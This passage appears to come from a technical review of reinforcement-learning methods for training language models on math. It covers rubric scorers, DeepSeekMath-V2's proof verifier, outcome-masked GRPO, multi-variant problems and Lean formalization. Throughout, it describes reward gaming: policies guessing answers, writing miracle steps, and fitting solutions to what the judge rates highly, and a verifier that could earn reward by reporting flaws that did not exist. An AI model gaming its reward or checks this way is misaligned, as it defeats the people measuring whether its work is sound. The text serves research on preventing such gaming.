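A reward for the reasoning itself could keep working when answers become easier to guess. Mang and colleagues tested such a reward on the small Qwen3 model whose miracle steps they had studied. For each problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a rubric that listed what a sound solution must establish but allowed any valid method. They trained a second small Qwen3 model to score solutions against these rubrics from 0 to 10, and used its score in place of the reward for a correct final answer.

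The policy solved 62.6% of AIME 2024 problems with valid reasoning at least once in 1,024 attempts, up from 26.7%. Across the team's tests, miracle steps fell from 175 to 50, and solutions that neglected a condition fell from 232 to 113. Errors that didn't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, which the team attributes to longer and more detailed solutions. Gemini both wrote the rubrics and judged whether the reasoning was valid, so the policy may partly have learned to write solutions that Gemini rates highly. The team compared Gemini's verdicts with human ones and found that Gemini didn't favor the rubric-trained model.

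Among solutions with correct answers that the scorer gave full marks, 17.6% still had flawed reasoning. The scorer also stays fixed during training, and Mang and colleagues warn that it may undervalue valid methods that an improving policy discovers. The team dropped every problem on which Gemini's answer differed from the reference, so the rubrics don't cover problems that are too hard for Gemini, which a stronger policy would need next.

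Shao and colleagues at DeepSeek did not use final answers to train *DeepSeekMath-V2*. They collected 17,503 problems that ask for proofs and trained a verifier to score each proof as 0, 0.5 or 1, using mathematicians' scores as the target. The verifier could earn the full reward by giving a flawed proof the right low score, even if the flaws it described did not exist. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second model to check whether the reported flaws were real, and made its verdict part of the verifier's reward. The average quality of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its proof scores stayed equally accurate. The second model also measured that improvement, so some of it could reflect reports fitted to that model's scoring.

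The policy's reward then came 76% from the verifier's score for its proof and 24% from how accurately it assessed that proof itself. Unlike Mang and colleagues, the DeepSeek team kept retraining the verifier as the policy improved. For each new proof, they generated several independent reports and had the second model check any flaws the reports identified. If the second model confirmed enough of the reports that gave the lowest score, the proof got that score. In the last two rounds, this procedure replaced human labels entirely, and the team reports that the resulting labels agreed well with experts' judgments.

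Experts graded the finished model's best proofs. The model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university competition where the top human score was 90. These results relied on a long search, with 64 initial proofs per problem, 64 reports on each proof and up to 16 rounds of revision. They show that graded proofs can train a strong model, but measuring how much guessing the grading prevented would require a matching run trained on final answers.

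He and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect graders to miss some flaws. A grader that reads a solution in one pass, without writing anything itself, can check a step only if the step follows quickly from what came before. If a solution states that a long search found no other candidates, the grader would have to redo the search to check that claim. Mang and colleagues' scorer and the DeepSeek verifier both write an analysis first, so this limit doesn't apply to them directly, but they still have to do the work that the solution leaves out.

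### Withholding updates from the answer

GRPO trains on the answer tokens as well as the reasoning, so a policy can learn to write an answer without learning to derive it. To prevent this, *Don't Peek at the Answer* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes outcome-masked GRPO (OM-GRPO), which still uses the answer to determine the reward but leaves the tokens inside the answer box out of the update.

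The method was developed for training without labels. A rollout's reward depends on how common its answer is in the group, so if 10 of 16 rollouts answer 720, each gets 0.625, plus a fixed reward for correct formatting. To make the estimate more reliable, the policy also reads its own solutions in pairs and gives a short answer after each pair. With eight rollouts, this adds 56 answers to the original eight.

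The table shows average scores over nine tests, five of them in mathematics.

| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | 28.0% | 29.5% |
| Correct labels, ordinary GRPO | 35.6% | 31.5% | 43.9% |
| Majority answers as labels | 32.6% | 30.9% | 41.4% |
| OM-GRPO without the mask | 34.2% | 30.7% | 42.2% |
| OM-GRPO | 35.2% | 31.2% | 43.3% |

The mask adds only about 0.5 to 1 point, but it matters more for stability. Training with majority voting eventually collapsed, with the model giving the same final answer to different problems, and the table shows its best checkpoint from before the collapse. When Ye and colleagues let the answer tokens receive a quarter of the normal update, training stayed stable. Training slowly got worse with half the normal update and collapsed quickly with three quarters. On the five mathematics tests alone, the seven-billion-parameter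 model averaged 46.9% with OM-GRPO and 48.4% with correct labels, so the method doesn't fully replace correct labels.

Ye and colleagues did not test the mask on guessable problems or wrong stored labels, and they did not measure how often the reasoning was valid. In principle, the mask should reduce memorization of single answers. It can't stop a false rule from spreading, because the tokens that state the rule still receive the full update. The answer can also appear in the chain of thought long before the final boxed answer. In He and colleagues' experiments on AIME 2024, the first three quarters of the largest model's chain already contained the answer for 68% of the problems.

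Process rewards did not prevent collapse in Ye and colleagues' setting, where baselines that used a separate model to score the steps also broke down quickly. This suggests that training with an imperfect judge and no labels is risky, but it is not a direct test of the rubric or proof-verification methods.

### Larger answers and several variants

Developers can also change the problems, as two benchmarks mentioned by Ren and colleagues do. FrontierMath uses answers that are hard to guess, and MATH-Perturb alters problems so that brute force no longer works. Both are for testing models, so they provide no direct evidence that these changes would help in training.

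A blind guess will almost never match a large or complicated answer. Such an answer offers less protection against a guessed formula, as in the earlier example of the sum of 40 cubes.

Testing a policy on several numerical variants of one problem can expose a false rule, such as the one for counting divisors that works for 36 but fails for 100. If a policy must answer three variants correctly to earn a reward, and has an independent 5% chance of guessing each one, it gets all three right about once in 8,000 attempts. However, variants expose a false rule only if it fails on at least one of them. Three cubics that all have three real solutions would still reward a policy that assumes every cubic has three. A policy that relies on a correct pattern without having proved it would also pass every variant.

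Requiring all the answers also makes it rarer for a policy to earn the reward by solving the problem. A policy that solves each variant 80% of the time gets all three right only 51% of the time if its errors are independent. Every variant also needs its own reference answer. If each reference answer independently has a 5% chance of being wrong, about 14% of three-part problems contain at least one wrong answer. A program that computes the answers would avoid most of these errors, but many competition problems don't come with one.

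### Machine-checked proofs

Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. A policy that has to prove its answer in Lean can still guess the answer, but it gets no reward until it proves the guess. Requiring a proof also keeps the policy from being rewarded for a wrong reference answer, as long as the formal statement is faithful to the problem. For example, no rollout can contain a valid proof that the interior angles of a hexagon add up to 540 degrees.

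Using Lean moves the difficulty to translating problems into formal statements. *SAGE* (Hirtz, Jafarrahmani and colleagues, 2026) emphasizes that Lean will accept a statement that leaves out a condition. A mistranslation that makes the statement false only wastes rollouts, but one that makes it trivial creates a new kind of guessable problem, in which an easy proof earns the reward for a hard one.

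Problems that ask for an answer are especially hard to formalize, because Lean needs a statement to prove. A developer can put the answer into the statement, but then any mistake in the answer becomes part of the statement. The developer can instead ask for a proof that an answer exists, but this can leave a loophole. For instance, a policy could prove that x² − 5x + 6 = 0 has a set of solutions by naming "the set of all solutions", without finding 2 and 3.

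Hirtz and colleagues tested translation on 300 problems from Omni-MATH, nearly all of which ask for an answer. A simpler method without access to solutions put a guessed answer into the statement in 70.9% of cases. Their own system, which repairs its translations using feedback from Lean and a language model, reduced this to 2.7%. It produced a faithful translation on the first try for 50.3% of the problems and within four tries for 73.3%. Another language model judged faithfulness, so some accepted translations may still be wrong. The system did better on 175 olympiad problems, translating 87.4% of them faithfully within four tries.

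*Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) starts from 50,000 problems that already have a Lean version. A language model judged that about 36,000 of them had a unique answer, and the method replaces each of those answers with a slot for candidate answers. It generates wrong candidates through random changes, such as adding a number or substituting 0. A policy would produce more plausible wrong answers.

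In training, the policy would also have to write the proof in Lean, which is a separate skill from solving the problem. A rollout with correct reasoning in ordinary language but no complete formal proof would get no reward.
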